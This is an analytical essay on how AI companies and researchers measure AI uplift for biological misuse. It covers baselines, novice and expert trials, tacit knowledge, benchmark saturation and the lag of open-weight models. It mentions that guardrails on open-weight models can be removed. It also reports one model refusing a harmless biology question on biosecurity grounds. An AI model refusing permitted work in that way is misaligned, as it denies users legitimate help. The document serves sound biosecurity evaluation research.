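In 2024 the main alternatives to an open model were search engines, books and models that companies kept on their own computers. The same method gives different results when the alternatives include other powerful models that anyone can use. In an invented example, 5% of novices succeed at a dangerous task with the tools of 2021, and a company must add strong safeguards if its model raises that figure by at least ten percentage points.

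| Model, in order of release | Novices who succeed | Increase over the tools of 2021 | Increase over the best model already available |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25% | 20 points | 20 points |
| Second | 33% | 28 points | 8 points |
| Third | 41% | 36 points | 8 points |
| Fourth | 49% | 44 points | 8 points |

The first model crosses the threshold under either baseline. If its developer ignores the result and releases it without safeguards, all three later models pass under the current baseline, although each is more dangerous than the one that failed. Under the 2021 baseline, all four models fail. The ratchet objection to the current baseline is that the standard only moves towards more risk, and the least careful company determines how fast.

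Defenders of the current baseline can point out that it correctly answers the narrower question of how much one company's decision changes the risk. If the fourth company withholds its model, novices can still use the third one, so their success rate is only eight points lower than it would be if the fourth were released. Everybody also loses whatever the fourth model would have contributed to medicine or defence. The 2021 baseline would make withholding the model appear to prevent a 44-point increase.

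But every company can make the same argument, which is how the success rate in the table rises to 49%. The argument also assumes that the attacker can use the rival's model. An expensive or restricted model, like a large retailer's customer records, may be available only to some attackers.

Google uses both baselines. It compares a model with a world without generative AI to decide whether the model has reached a critical level. It may then consider other companies' publicly available models when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If a rival's model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, Google considers its own release less likely to add much risk. It applies similar reasoning to security, because protecting one model achieves less if thieves or customers can get an equivalent one elsewhere.

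Because Google's threshold uses a fixed baseline, rivals' releases don't affect whether a model reaches it, but they can affect how Google responds when one does. In 2025, OpenAI also allowed itself to adjust its requirements if another developer released a highly capable model without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI publicly acknowledged the change.

In its earlier policy, Anthropic committed to reducing the absolute risk from its models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. It gave up that commitment in February 2026, explaining that if careful companies stopped while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic says in its current policy that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for.

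The new policy requires Anthropic to publish a risk report every three to six months, analysing the absolute risk that remains from each threat after its safeguards. The company also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from other developers' models. In the invented example, the fourth company would have to report that 49% of novices succeed, as well as the eight-point increase.

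Further rules apply if Anthropic finds that the absolute risk from the industry's models is high and relies partly on a marginal argument to go ahead. It then has to publish:

- what it knows about how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors
- how that comparison affected its assessment
- the benefits of keeping or improving its models
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

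The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally approve a risk report. If a marginal argument plays a major role in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must also approve it.

These rules make it harder to use a marginal argument unnoticed. They also partly answer the ratchet objection, because a series of reports would show the absolute risk rising even if each step were small. But Anthropic itself decides whether the industry's risk is high and whether the argument played a major role. The company may also redact parts of the published report, though it must disclose doing so.

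Anthropic has also promised to delay development in some circumstances. If it has a clear lead over its competitors, or if all of them can make a strong case that their models are safe, it will hold its own models to a comparable standard. These promises apply only to models that could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research, so they would not cover a model that was dangerous only because of its knowledge of biology. For such a model, the policy sets no level of absolute risk above which the board and the trust would have to refuse.

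## How much does AI help with biology depend on who is being helped?

The companies' biological thresholds depend on what a novice or an expert could do with a model's help. Public studies of that help have covered biologists with doctorates, students, and people who had never worked in a laboratory. But their tasks ranged from planning an attack on paper to growing cells, so the results don't clearly show who gains most.

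### Written plans

In RAND's red-team study *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), participants ranging from novices to biologists played the part of attackers. They planned hypothetical attacks using either the internet alone or the internet and an AI model. The study found no statistically significant difference in how workable the two groups' plans were.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) compared 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students. Half of each group could use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half could use only the internet. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, the experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and the students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher. The differences in completeness scores were 0.82 points for the experts and 0.41 for the students.

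The experts therefore gained at least twice as much as the students on both measures. But *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review of the field (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026), describes the overall improvement in accuracy as mild at most and not statistically significant. With about 25 people in each condition, chance could easily explain the difference between experts and students. Both studies also tested early models, and neither tested whether anyone could carry out a plan.

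### Novices at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found much larger gains. The study, by the AI data company Scale AI and the biosecurity research organisation SecureBio, gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks done entirely on a computer. They had plenty of time, up to 13 hours for the longest task. Those in the AI group could use several leading models from the first half of 2025 and compare their answers.

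Ten participants had backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and psychology. They answered the written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between using AI and working without it. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. They did the long coding tasks, and each typically did one task, either with AI or without it.

Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The AI users did better on seven of the eight tests. They also beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. On a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, for example, novices with AI scored 27.7% and virologists 22.2%. Experts did better on a test of molecular biology, scoring 32.5% to the novices' 25.3%.

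The conditions of the comparison favoured the novices, who had AI and up to an hour and a half on these tests, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and no AI. The comparison shows that a novice with AI and time can outscore a hurried expert without AI, but an expert attacker could use AI too. The written results also depend heavily on ten people, and some of the study's participants had worked on testing AI models, so they may have used them better than most novices would.

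AI made no clear difference on one long virology problem. Novices with AI scored 53.4%, and those without it scored 58.2%. The researchers had given every participant the key scientific paper. They suspect this removed most of AI's advantage, because participants only had to understand the method, not find it. Only about 15 people attempted the problem, so this is a weak test, but it fits the idea that how much a model helps depends on what the recipient already has.

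### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a small pilot trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make harmless bacteria produce a particular protein. All ten could use the internet, and five could also use OpenAI's o1 model. Each person had two attempts at the procedure, which took about three days.

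| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Tests confirmed the protein | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The AI group did better on every measure, but by the end the groups differed by only one person. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, which may have hidden some of the model's effect. Romero-Severson and colleagues didn't treat the result as proof of uplift. They concluded that such trials should focus on observing how people use AI, because a trial large enough for firm statistics is so hard to run.

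Their observations show how AI can mislead a beginner. In earlier trials, a version of ChatGPT that used video and speech often told people to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one. The o1 model seemed to avoid this problem, but some users found its answers so long that reading them slowed the work.

The research organisation Active Site ran a much larger trial in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. According to METR (2026), an AI evaluation organisation that had a researcher on the team, written tests weren't enough because they left it unclear whether a novice could use a model's knowledge to do laboratory work. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

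In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects. They randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use it with the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the filters companies use to block dangerous biology questions. Everybody had four hours of training in using AI before learning which group they were in.

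The participants then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks. The tasks modelled the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, but used materials that couldn't produce anything dangerous. The laboratory supplied the equipment and told people what to achieve, but not how. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance.

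AI users had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks. The gap was clearest in growing cells, where 68.8% of AI users succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and AI users succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. It was significant among people who attended nearly every session (79.7% against 62.5%), but people may attend more often when their work is going well, so the comparison that includes everyone is more reliable.

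So few people completed the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed an improvement. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rate they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised success from 6.6% to about 12%. So the lack of a significant difference is much better evidence against a huge effect than against a moderate one.

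After the trial, the researchers used a statistical model to combine the evidence from all five tasks. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both a moderate decrease in success and more than a doubling. Under the model, the probability that AI helps was 85.5%. This evidence is useful but weaker than the main comparison, because the researchers chose the analysis after low completion rates had made their original plan uninformative.

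The trial also measured how far people got before they stopped. A larger share of the AI group completed 21 of 22 intermediate steps. This suggests that AI helped novices start and get further, even though it didn't clearly help them finish. Someone with more than eight weeks might turn that progress into success. But a real attacker would also have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory and combine the separate tasks, none of which the trial tested.

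### What does four times as accurate mean?

The interval that Zhang and colleagues give for their figure of 4.16, 2.63 to 6.87, is for an odds ratio, though the figure sounds like a ratio of two accuracies. Odds are successes divided by failures, so a person who is right 5% of the time has odds of 5 to 95, or about 0.053.

After statistical adjustment, AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. If 4.16 is an odds ratio, the result should be:

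new odds = 0.053 × 4.16 ≈ 0.22

new accuracy = 0.22 / (1 + 0.22) ≈ 18%

This is close to the reported 4.16, so that figure appears to be an odds ratio. If it were a ratio of accuracies, 5% would have become nearly 21%. Accuracy rose by a factor of about three and a half, or about 12 percentage points, and novices with AI still got more than four in five answers wrong.

Published results for particular tasks show how far the ratio and the difference can diverge. The first four rows of the table come from Zhang and colleagues, and the last two come from the Active Site trial.

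| Task | Internet only | With AI | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problem-solving questions | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.43 | 22.6 points |
| Questions about laboratory work with pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% | 3.97 | 30.9 points |
| A coding task in biology | 16.7% | 77.8% | 4.66 | 61.1 points |
| Long virology problem, with the key paper supplied | 58.2% | 53.4% | 0.92 | −4.8 points |
| Growing cells in the laboratory | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 | 13.5 points |
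| All three core laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 | −1.4 points |

The virology questions have the highest ratio, but the coding task has by far the largest difference. For growing cells, the ratio is only 1.25, but the difference is 13.5 points, slightly more than the 12-point difference that produced the headline ratio of 4.16. On another of Zhang and colleagues' coding tasks, both groups scored zero, so the ratio is undefined.

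A high success rate without AI also limits the ratio of success with AI to success without it. People who succeed 55.3% of the time without AI can do at most about 1.8 times as well with it, which would be a 100% success rate. So a study that reports only ratios will tend to make AI look most helpful to the people who were worst at the task.

When few people succeed without AI, even a large relative improvement may add few successes. For the three core laboratory tasks together, Hong and colleagues' statistical model estimated that the success rate with AI was 1.32 times the rate without it. That would raise the success rate from 6.6% to 8.7%. At the top of the model's interval, 2.35 times, the rate would be about 15.5%, and more than four in five novices would still fail.

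However, a low test score doesn't necessarily mean that someone is incompetent. Suppose a project required five correct answers in a row, with no second chances. A novice who is right 5% of the time would succeed about once in 3.2 million attempts. If AI raised that accuracy to 17%, the novice would succeed about once in 7,000 attempts. The chance of success would be about 450 times higher, but the project would still almost certainly fail.

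But a low score doesn't show that a person can't do the work. Virologists scored only 22.2% on one of these tests, and they run experiments successfully. The questions are deliberately difficult, and a multiple-choice answer counts as correct only if the person identifies every true statement in a list. In real work, people can also look things up, notice a failure and try again. The tests measure whether AI improves answers to hard questions, but not what score a person needs to carry out a project.

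Novices scored only 5.1% on the virology questions without AI, so they may have understood very little, and almost any real understanding would produce a large ratio. For comparison, someone who guessed at random whether each of four statements was true would get all four right 1 time in 16, or about 6%, though many questions had more statements and were harder to guess.

### Why were the laboratory results weaker?

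Part of the explanation is probably that AI can supply knowledge but can't do the physical work. Participants in both groups of the Active Site trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that a demonstration may teach some skills better than text, such as keeping samples free of contamination or recognising healthy cells by eye.

Test questions also leave out work that a novice has to do in a laboratory. The expert who wrote the question has already identified the problem, described it in the right technical terms and included the relevant facts. A novice whose experiment has failed may not know which details matter, and so can't ask a good question, and may also fail to notice a bad answer. For example, if a model says to press a red button that doesn't exist, an experienced biologist would blame the model, but a beginner might keep looking for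 the button.

Some of the laboratory failures happened before any practical work began. One task included choosing DNA sequences and materials on a computer, and the models often gave wrong answers. AI users submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the other group but were no more likely to request the right ones. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a later reanalysis, also attributes part of the low success rate to the models' mistakes.

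The participants may also not have used the models as well as they could have. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph can show a model what has gone wrong. But people who used AI more, or uploaded more images, were not significantly more successful at growing cells, so simply persuading novices to use AI more might not have changed the result.

Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, people with AI came to think it was helping them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. The two groups reported similar effort and frustration, so the AI users' disappointment probably wasn't just a reaction to hard work. The diverging opinions suggest that people who haven't tried AI for a task are poor judges of how much it would help.

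The laboratory trial also set a harder test, since people had to succeed at all three core tasks. As a hypothetical example, if AI raised the chance of success at each of three independent tasks from 40% to 50%, the chance of completing all three would almost double, from 6.4% to 12.5%. But in a group of 77 people, that would be about ten successes instead of five, and a few lucky or unlucky participants could hide the difference.

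The two studies therefore differ in their participants, their measures of success, the kind of help people needed and whether the work was physical. Chan and colleagues warn against comparing such estimates directly. They recommend measuring separately how well people find information, plan experiments, solve problems, do the physical work and recover from failure. A single uplift figure could hide a large gain in one of these and no gain in another.

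### Which recipients gain most?

Hong and colleagues found no sign that the effect of AI depended on participants' prior experience of biology, prior experience of AI or score for non-verbal reasoning. They could test this only on the cell-growing task, because too few people succeeded at the harder ones. The evidence is therefore too limited to count against judging outputs by who receives them.

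The participants also had similar levels of experience, with 84% scoring between 0 and 10 on a 30-point scale of experience in biology. The trial could compare complete beginners with people who had taken a few classes, but not with working scientists. Finding no difference among novices doesn't rule out a large difference between novices and experts.

Chan and colleagues suggest that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Experts in a neighbouring field could use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge, while experts in the relevant field would mainly work faster and get help with problems. This is plausible, and OpenAI's 2024 results lend it some support, but it rests mostly on reasoning rather than measurement.

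They also distinguish attackers by their situation. People working alone mainly gain information and help with problems. An organised group can do more with the same information because its members can combine skills and equipment. Insiders, such as laboratory employees, may already have access that lets them avoid checks. A state programme may gain relatively little because it is already highly capable, but a modest improvement there could matter more than a large one for a novice.

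The answer depends on whether the gain is measured as a ratio or a difference, and on what the recipient can do with it. In the earlier invented example of 1,000 novices and five well-resourced teams, AI raised each novice's chance of success fivefold and each team's fourfold, but the teams gained 30 percentage points and the novices only 0.4. No public trial has produced real figures for such teams.

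As of December 2026, there appears to be no public controlled trial of how much AI helps experienced biologists in a wet lab. The controlled laboratory evidence in Chan and colleagues' September 2026 review comes from novices. The review also describes CRISPR-GPT, an AI system that helped junior researchers carry out successful gene-editing experiments. This shows that trained people can work well with AI, but not how well they would have done without it.

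In a 2026 safety report on its Claude Mythos Preview model, Anthropic said that biologists with PhDs did significantly better on written biology tasks with AI than with the internet alone, although even their best plans were not fully workable. The results from novices show why written tests can't replace a laboratory trial. Readers who had seen only Zhang and colleagues' study of novices might have expected a far larger effect in the laboratory than Hong and colleagues found. For experts, a written test could overestimate or underestimate the effect in the laboratory, since they already have the practical skills that novices lack.

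A trial of experts would be harder to run. Experienced biologists are expensive to recruit, and a routine task would show little improvement because most of them could already do it. A task difficult enough to show whether AI helped them might come too close to dangerous work. The gap is understandable, but it means the companies have much less evidence for their expert-team thresholds than for their novice thresholds.

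### When the model does better alone

On many of Zhang and colleagues' tests, models working alone scored higher than novices who could use them, so many novices would have done better by copying a good model's answer. On the molecular biology questions, models alone scored 49.2% and novices with AI scored 25.3%. On a broader set of questions about biological research, the scores were 60.5% and 42.2%.

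About 83% of people with AI tried to check its answers, and about half were unsure what to do when comparing different models. Checking is normally sensible, but someone who knows little about a subject may reject a correct answer or choose the wrong one of two. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to score better.

There were exceptions. On questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test covering many subjects, novices with AI scored 27.8%, while the best unaided model scored 21.1% and the average one 10.7%. A few participants found some of the questions posted in full online, so the novices' score may be too high. On the questions about work with pathogens, novices with AI and the average unaided model scored almost the same.

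The attacker profiles in the companies' policies mainly cover training and resources, but these results suggest that how much AI helps can also depend on how well a person uses it and judges when to trust it. Two people with the same degree and budget may get very different amounts of help from the same model.

They also suggest that the recipient's knowledge of biology matters less for some tasks than for others. If a model can answer a written question completely, a novice can copy the answer as easily as an expert, but the recipient's skills matter when the answer has to be turned into physical work. To judge whether an output is more hazardous when an expert receives it, an assessor therefore has to ask how much of the task remains after the model has answered.

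### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Much of what remains is practical skill, or tacit knowledge. If novices can't get it from a model, a company can worry less about what its model tells them. Researchers disagree about how much protection the need for this skill gives.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) is a standard source for the view that expertise and organisation, not just materials and instructions, have held back weapons programmes. Romero-Severson and colleagues similarly consider practical skill one of the main barriers for novices, and describe a large gap between designing a biological threat with AI and making it. Chan and colleagues conclude from the controlled laboratory studies that tacit knowledge and physical work "remain substantial barriers".

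In the 2025 RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey argue that relying on the need for tacit knowledge as a safeguard creates a false sense of security. They cite a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical work to build an explosive. They also cite past efforts to write down the steps for producing viruses as evidence that words can convey much of what a technical project needs. In conversations with three AI models from 2024, they found that the models gave accurate guidance for a demanding virology task. They conclude that models can already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons.

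The Norwegian case shows that a determined person working outside an institution can sometimes learn difficult practical work. But it's a single case, chosen because it succeeded, so we can't tell from it how many others tried and failed. It also concerns chemistry rather than biology. The conversations with the models are evidence about the quality of the instructions, not about whether a novice could follow them. The Active Site trial tested whether novices could, though with less dangerous tasks, and most failed.

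SecureBio's scientists make a more detailed case against the barrier. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the term covers skills of very different difficulty. They describe an existing classification with three types:

- *weak* tacit knowledge, which experts could write down but often haven't
- *somatic* tacit knowledge, such as muscle memory
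- *communal* tacit knowledge, which a team holds between its members

The type of knowledge affects what a model could supply. AI might provide weak tacit knowledge once somebody has put it into words, but a person still has to practise a movement, and someone working alone still lacks a team. These distinctions don't show how hard each skill is to learn, so Jia and colleagues order skills by how long they take to learn. They estimate that basic manual techniques take days with supervision, or weeks without it. They put following a procedure reliably and recognising common failures at weeks to months, and diagnosing a new kind of failure at years.

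They accept that expert judgement is a real barrier, but argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, which many people have. They cite an estimate that US institutions awarded 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and note that about 7,500 students a year, some of them in high school, enter an international competition in engineering biological systems.

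These figures show that ordinary people can learn laboratory work, but most had teachers, equipment and colleagues, so the figures are weaker evidence about a person learning alone from a screen. The disagreement depends mainly on whether a dangerous project needs only the easier skills. If it also needs someone who can diagnose unfamiliar failures, the large number of biology graduates is much less relevant.

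The Active Site trial gives both sides some support. More than half of the people without AI learned to grow cells within eight weeks, although the researchers had expected this to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor. That fits Jia and colleagues' view of basic skills. But only 6.6% of the same group completed all three core tasks, so learning one skill didn't mean people could do the whole sequence.

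If the critics are right that people can easily learn laboratory skills without AI, novices pose a higher absolute risk than many assume. But AI may then add less to that risk by teaching those skills, because people can already learn them from books, videos and practice. The Norwegian case supports both points, since it shows what one person could do without a chatbot. AI would add more risk if it supplied the expert judgement that takes years to acquire. It sometimes seems to do this on the written tests, but no laboratory trial has tested whether it can do so for a novice who already has the basic skills.

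Machines could also take over some of the practical work. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn written requests into experiments and operate the instruments. The person making the request needs less practical skill, but people still built the laboratory, prepared the materials and dealt with some equipment failures. The project didn't measure how much it would help a novice. Someone with access to such a laboratory would be less hindered by a lack of manual skill than the participants in the Active Site trial were.

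## How quickly do uplift findings go out of date?

The Active Site trial ended on 22 August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published its results 180 days later, on 18 February 2026. By then, anyone could use newer models than those in the trial. The results still accurately describe what those novices did with the models of mid-2025, but a developer who wants to know what novices could do with a model released in late 2026 has to work out which findings still apply.

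### Clumsy hands or bad advice?

A better chatbot might not help novices much if they failed because they lacked manual skill, but if the model gave them a bad plan, the next model might fix the problem within months. Rodriguez and colleagues, a team from SecureBio and RAND, tried to tell these causes apart by reading the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks. They looked closely at the task in which people chose materials and a method at a computer before doing the work by hand.

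In the original coding, 60 of the 77 people in the AI group requested materials, and 56 of them requested the right ones. Many of the 56 had requested several alternatives, only some of which were right. Only 12 succeeded, so counting all 56 as having a sound plan made it look as though nearly four in five people with such a plan had failed at the practical work. According to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and another four used the right materials with the wrong method.

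| | Original coding | Recoding from the notebooks |
|---|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| Made a choice that could have worked | 56 | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate among those whose choice could have worked | 21% | 41% |

Rodriguez and colleagues say that success at the practical step could be "as high as 41%", because the people who chose badly might have failed anyway. If a better model had given all 60 people the right advice, and the 31 who chose badly were as skilled at the practical work as the other 29, about 13 more people would have succeeded, bringing the total to 25 (42%). If none of the 31 could have done the practical work, the total would have stayed at 12 (20%). Manual skill would still matter a lot even at the higher figure, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable choice failed.

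The recoding may also exaggerate the role of bad advice. Someone who began with the right materials, failed through clumsiness and then switched to the wrong ones would count as having chosen badly. Nelly Mak, one of the team, had co-written Jia and colleagues' article against relying on the tacit knowledge barrier, which came out nine days earlier. Her part in both doesn't make the counts wrong, but interpreting a notebook takes judgement, so it would help if a second team repeated the work.

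Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they handle badly written questions much better. They infer that future trials could find greater uplift. This is good evidence that one cause of failure in 2025 has weakened, but the team ran no new trial with people, so they didn't measure uplift. A novice still has to believe the correct answer and carry it out, and may then get stuck at the next step.

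The recoded figures also cover only the AI group, so they don't allow a comparison with the control group. This task was the only step in the trial that a smaller share of AI users than of the control group completed. Better advice would have to make up for that small disadvantage before it produced any uplift here.

### Trials are slower than releases

According to METR, AI companies typically plan to release a model between a few days and a few weeks after training ends. Companies launched four new leading models during the eight-week Active Site trial. Preparing and running the trial occupied four people for more than a year, because they had to design and test the tasks, get ethical approval and recruit participants.

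METR concludes that running a trial for every release is unrealistic. It instead proposes a trial about every six months, each covering several models. Developers would still run quick written tests, or benchmarks, on every new model, and the trials would show how well benchmark scores predict what people can do. METR also mentions a continuous trial that recruits new participants as new models appear.

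In METR's view, a shortage of people who can organise a trial well is a bigger obstacle than money. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for a leading virology benchmark and $2.9 million for a broader biology one. Developers can reuse a benchmark, but METR points out that models often beat a new one within months.

Even with a new trial every six months, the newest public results would always come from a trial that had ended six to twelve months earlier, if each took as long to publish as Active Site's. METR thinks that experienced teams could work faster without losing rigour, and a team could also release its main result before finishing the full analysis. Until results were published, developers would have to rely on benchmarks.

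### When a benchmark stops telling models apart

A benchmark can show progress only while better models get higher scores. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), which analyses 39 models and 14 benchmarks from 2019 to 2025, describes how benchmarks saturate as the leading models approach the maximum score and their results hardly differ. Benchmarks saturate at different times, so the set of useful ones keeps changing, which makes it harder to compare models released years apart.

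Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a RAND report, studied this problem with item response theory. This method, which comes from educational testing, estimates the difficulty of each question together with the ability of each test-taker. In a common version, the chance of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

where *θ* is the test-taker's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. Suppose *a* is 1, an older model has an ability of 3 and a newer one has an ability of 4. On an easy question with a difficulty of 0, their chances are 95% and 98%. On a question with a difficulty of 3.5, they are 38% and 62%. The same improvement looks like 3 points on one question and 24 on the other.

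Ellison and colleagues found that many biology tasks no longer distinguish between models, but a group of harder ones still does. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that, in theory, matter for real-world risk. An average over all the tasks would understate recent progress because scores on the easy ones have almost no room to rise.

The research organisation Epoch AI is more pessimistic about the public tests. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, it reports that the publicly described benchmarks "have all rapidly saturated", including some designed to test practical laboratory skills, and that nobody can be certain what this implies for the actual risk.

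Researchers can replace a saturated benchmark with a harder one, but the new scores aren't comparable with the old. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) replaces LAB-Bench, a 2024 set of biology research tasks on which models had come close to the maximum score or beaten humans in several categories. The new benchmark has more than 1,900 tasks. It asks for written answers instead of multiple choice, and often requires the model to find the relevant paper or file itself. The models hadn't become worse, but their accuracy was between 26% and 46% lower than on LAB-Bench.

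One part of the older benchmark covered planning the same kind of laboratory work as the task Rodriguez and colleagues examined. Models had overtaken humans on that part, although Laurent and colleagues caution that the human scores have limitations. Yet mid-2025 models often gave novices the wrong plan.

*What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) suggests why a high score may not carry over to such a situation. Many people who can't name the capital of Laos could pick it out from a list of London, Paris, Rome and Vientiane. Similarly, a model that finds errors planted in a published procedure may be unable to help someone whose experiment has failed.

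Some newer tests still separate the leading models clearly. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), an unrelated benchmark despite its name, gave five AI agents the records of 20 real laboratory projects and asked them to decide what to do next. The agents met between 18% and 41% of the marking criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although their responses to one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. An experienced biologist could often supply such a hint, but a novice usually couldn't, so a model's score without help may understate how useful it would be to an expert.

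### The people change too

Uplift can also change even when the model stays the same. METR notes that many participants may be slow to learn how to use AI well, and that other developers may need months to build tools that make a model more useful. A trial soon after a model's release could therefore underestimate how much the model will help people a year later. Newer models respond better to poor questions, so their users need less practice.

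The control group also changes over time. Hong and colleagues blocked AI models on the control group's laptops and on the network. They also blocked email and messaging, and let participants read discussion forums but not post on them. In a survey at the end, four of the 76 people in the group said they had occasionally used AI to help with the study, and excluding them didn't change any conclusion. A team that repeats the trial in a few years with the same websites blocked still can't remove what participants have already learned from AI.

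Measured uplift would shrink if later control groups did better. For growing cells, the uplift was 13.5 percentage points (68.8% with AI against 55.3% without). If 65% of a later control group succeeded and the AI group's result stayed the same, the uplift would fall to 3.8 points. AI would seem less dangerous, although novices without a chatbot had become more capable and those with one were just as capable as before.

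METR considers the control group's result valuable in its own right, because experts had disagreed about how much novices could do without AI. A later team could compare its AI users with the 2025 control group, which would keep the baseline fixed. But participants would not have been randomly assigned to the two groups, so a difference could come from the recruits, the staff or the laboratory rather than the AI.

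### How soon can anyone download the same ability?

The companies that own the models in the Active Site trial can add filters or withdraw access. That protection matters less once an equally capable open-weight model is available. Analysts estimate how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, which people can use only through the developer's service, by taking an open-weight model's score and finding when a closed model first reached it.

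*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applied this method to a general index of ability. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were released on 4 November 2026, matched a closed model that had come out 64 days earlier. By 3 December no open-weight model had scored higher, so the delay had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

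The delay also depends on the subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists estimates for general ability and for cyberattacks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that the delay for cyberattacks was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and has since shortened.

| Estimate | Subject | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
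| AISI, July 2026 | Cyberattacks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyberattacks | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 3 months for the best model, 6 for the best American one |

These figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, found a delay of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones. The difference would make sense if developers had tuned open-weight models to the public tests, deliberately or not.

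None of the estimates measures biology. The closest evidence is an anecdote in *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), in which a molecular biologist marked several models' answers to one harmless research question. Two open-weight models scored 85% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 75%, while the newer Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer on biosecurity grounds. One question and one marker are far too few to rank the models, but the refusal shows that the lag in ability isn't all that matters, because a company's filters protect only its own service. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes that people can also remove an open-weight model's guardrails.

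In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that downloadable models trail the leading models in general ability by about three months on average. If that applied to the models in the Active Site trial, people could download something equally capable well before Hong and colleagues published. If the longer delay on private benchmarks applied instead, they could do so around the time of publication or shortly afterwards. Either way, companies had little time to act on the findings while they still controlled access to that level of ability.

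METR bases its six-monthly schedule on the assumption that a company can tighten its safeguards after a worrying result, and says this assumption fails for irreversible releases. Suppose a trial finds that a model raises novices' success rate by 3 percentage points, but two years later, with better tools and more practice, the same model raises it by 10. The developer of a closed model can discover this in a second trial and restrict access, but the developer of an open-weight model has to foresee it at release, when only the 3-point result is available.

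Such a forecast can also be too pessimistic. Within two years, defences may have improved, or better models may have made the old one irrelevant to an attacker. But the developer can't reverse its decision if the forecast proves too optimistic, so it has a stronger reason to consider future users than a company that can.

### A report every three to six months

Anthropic is due to publish a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers all the models the company offers publicly on a date no more than 30 days before publication, so Anthropic reassesses older models alongside new ones. Between reports, it will publish a separate analysis if it releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed publicly.

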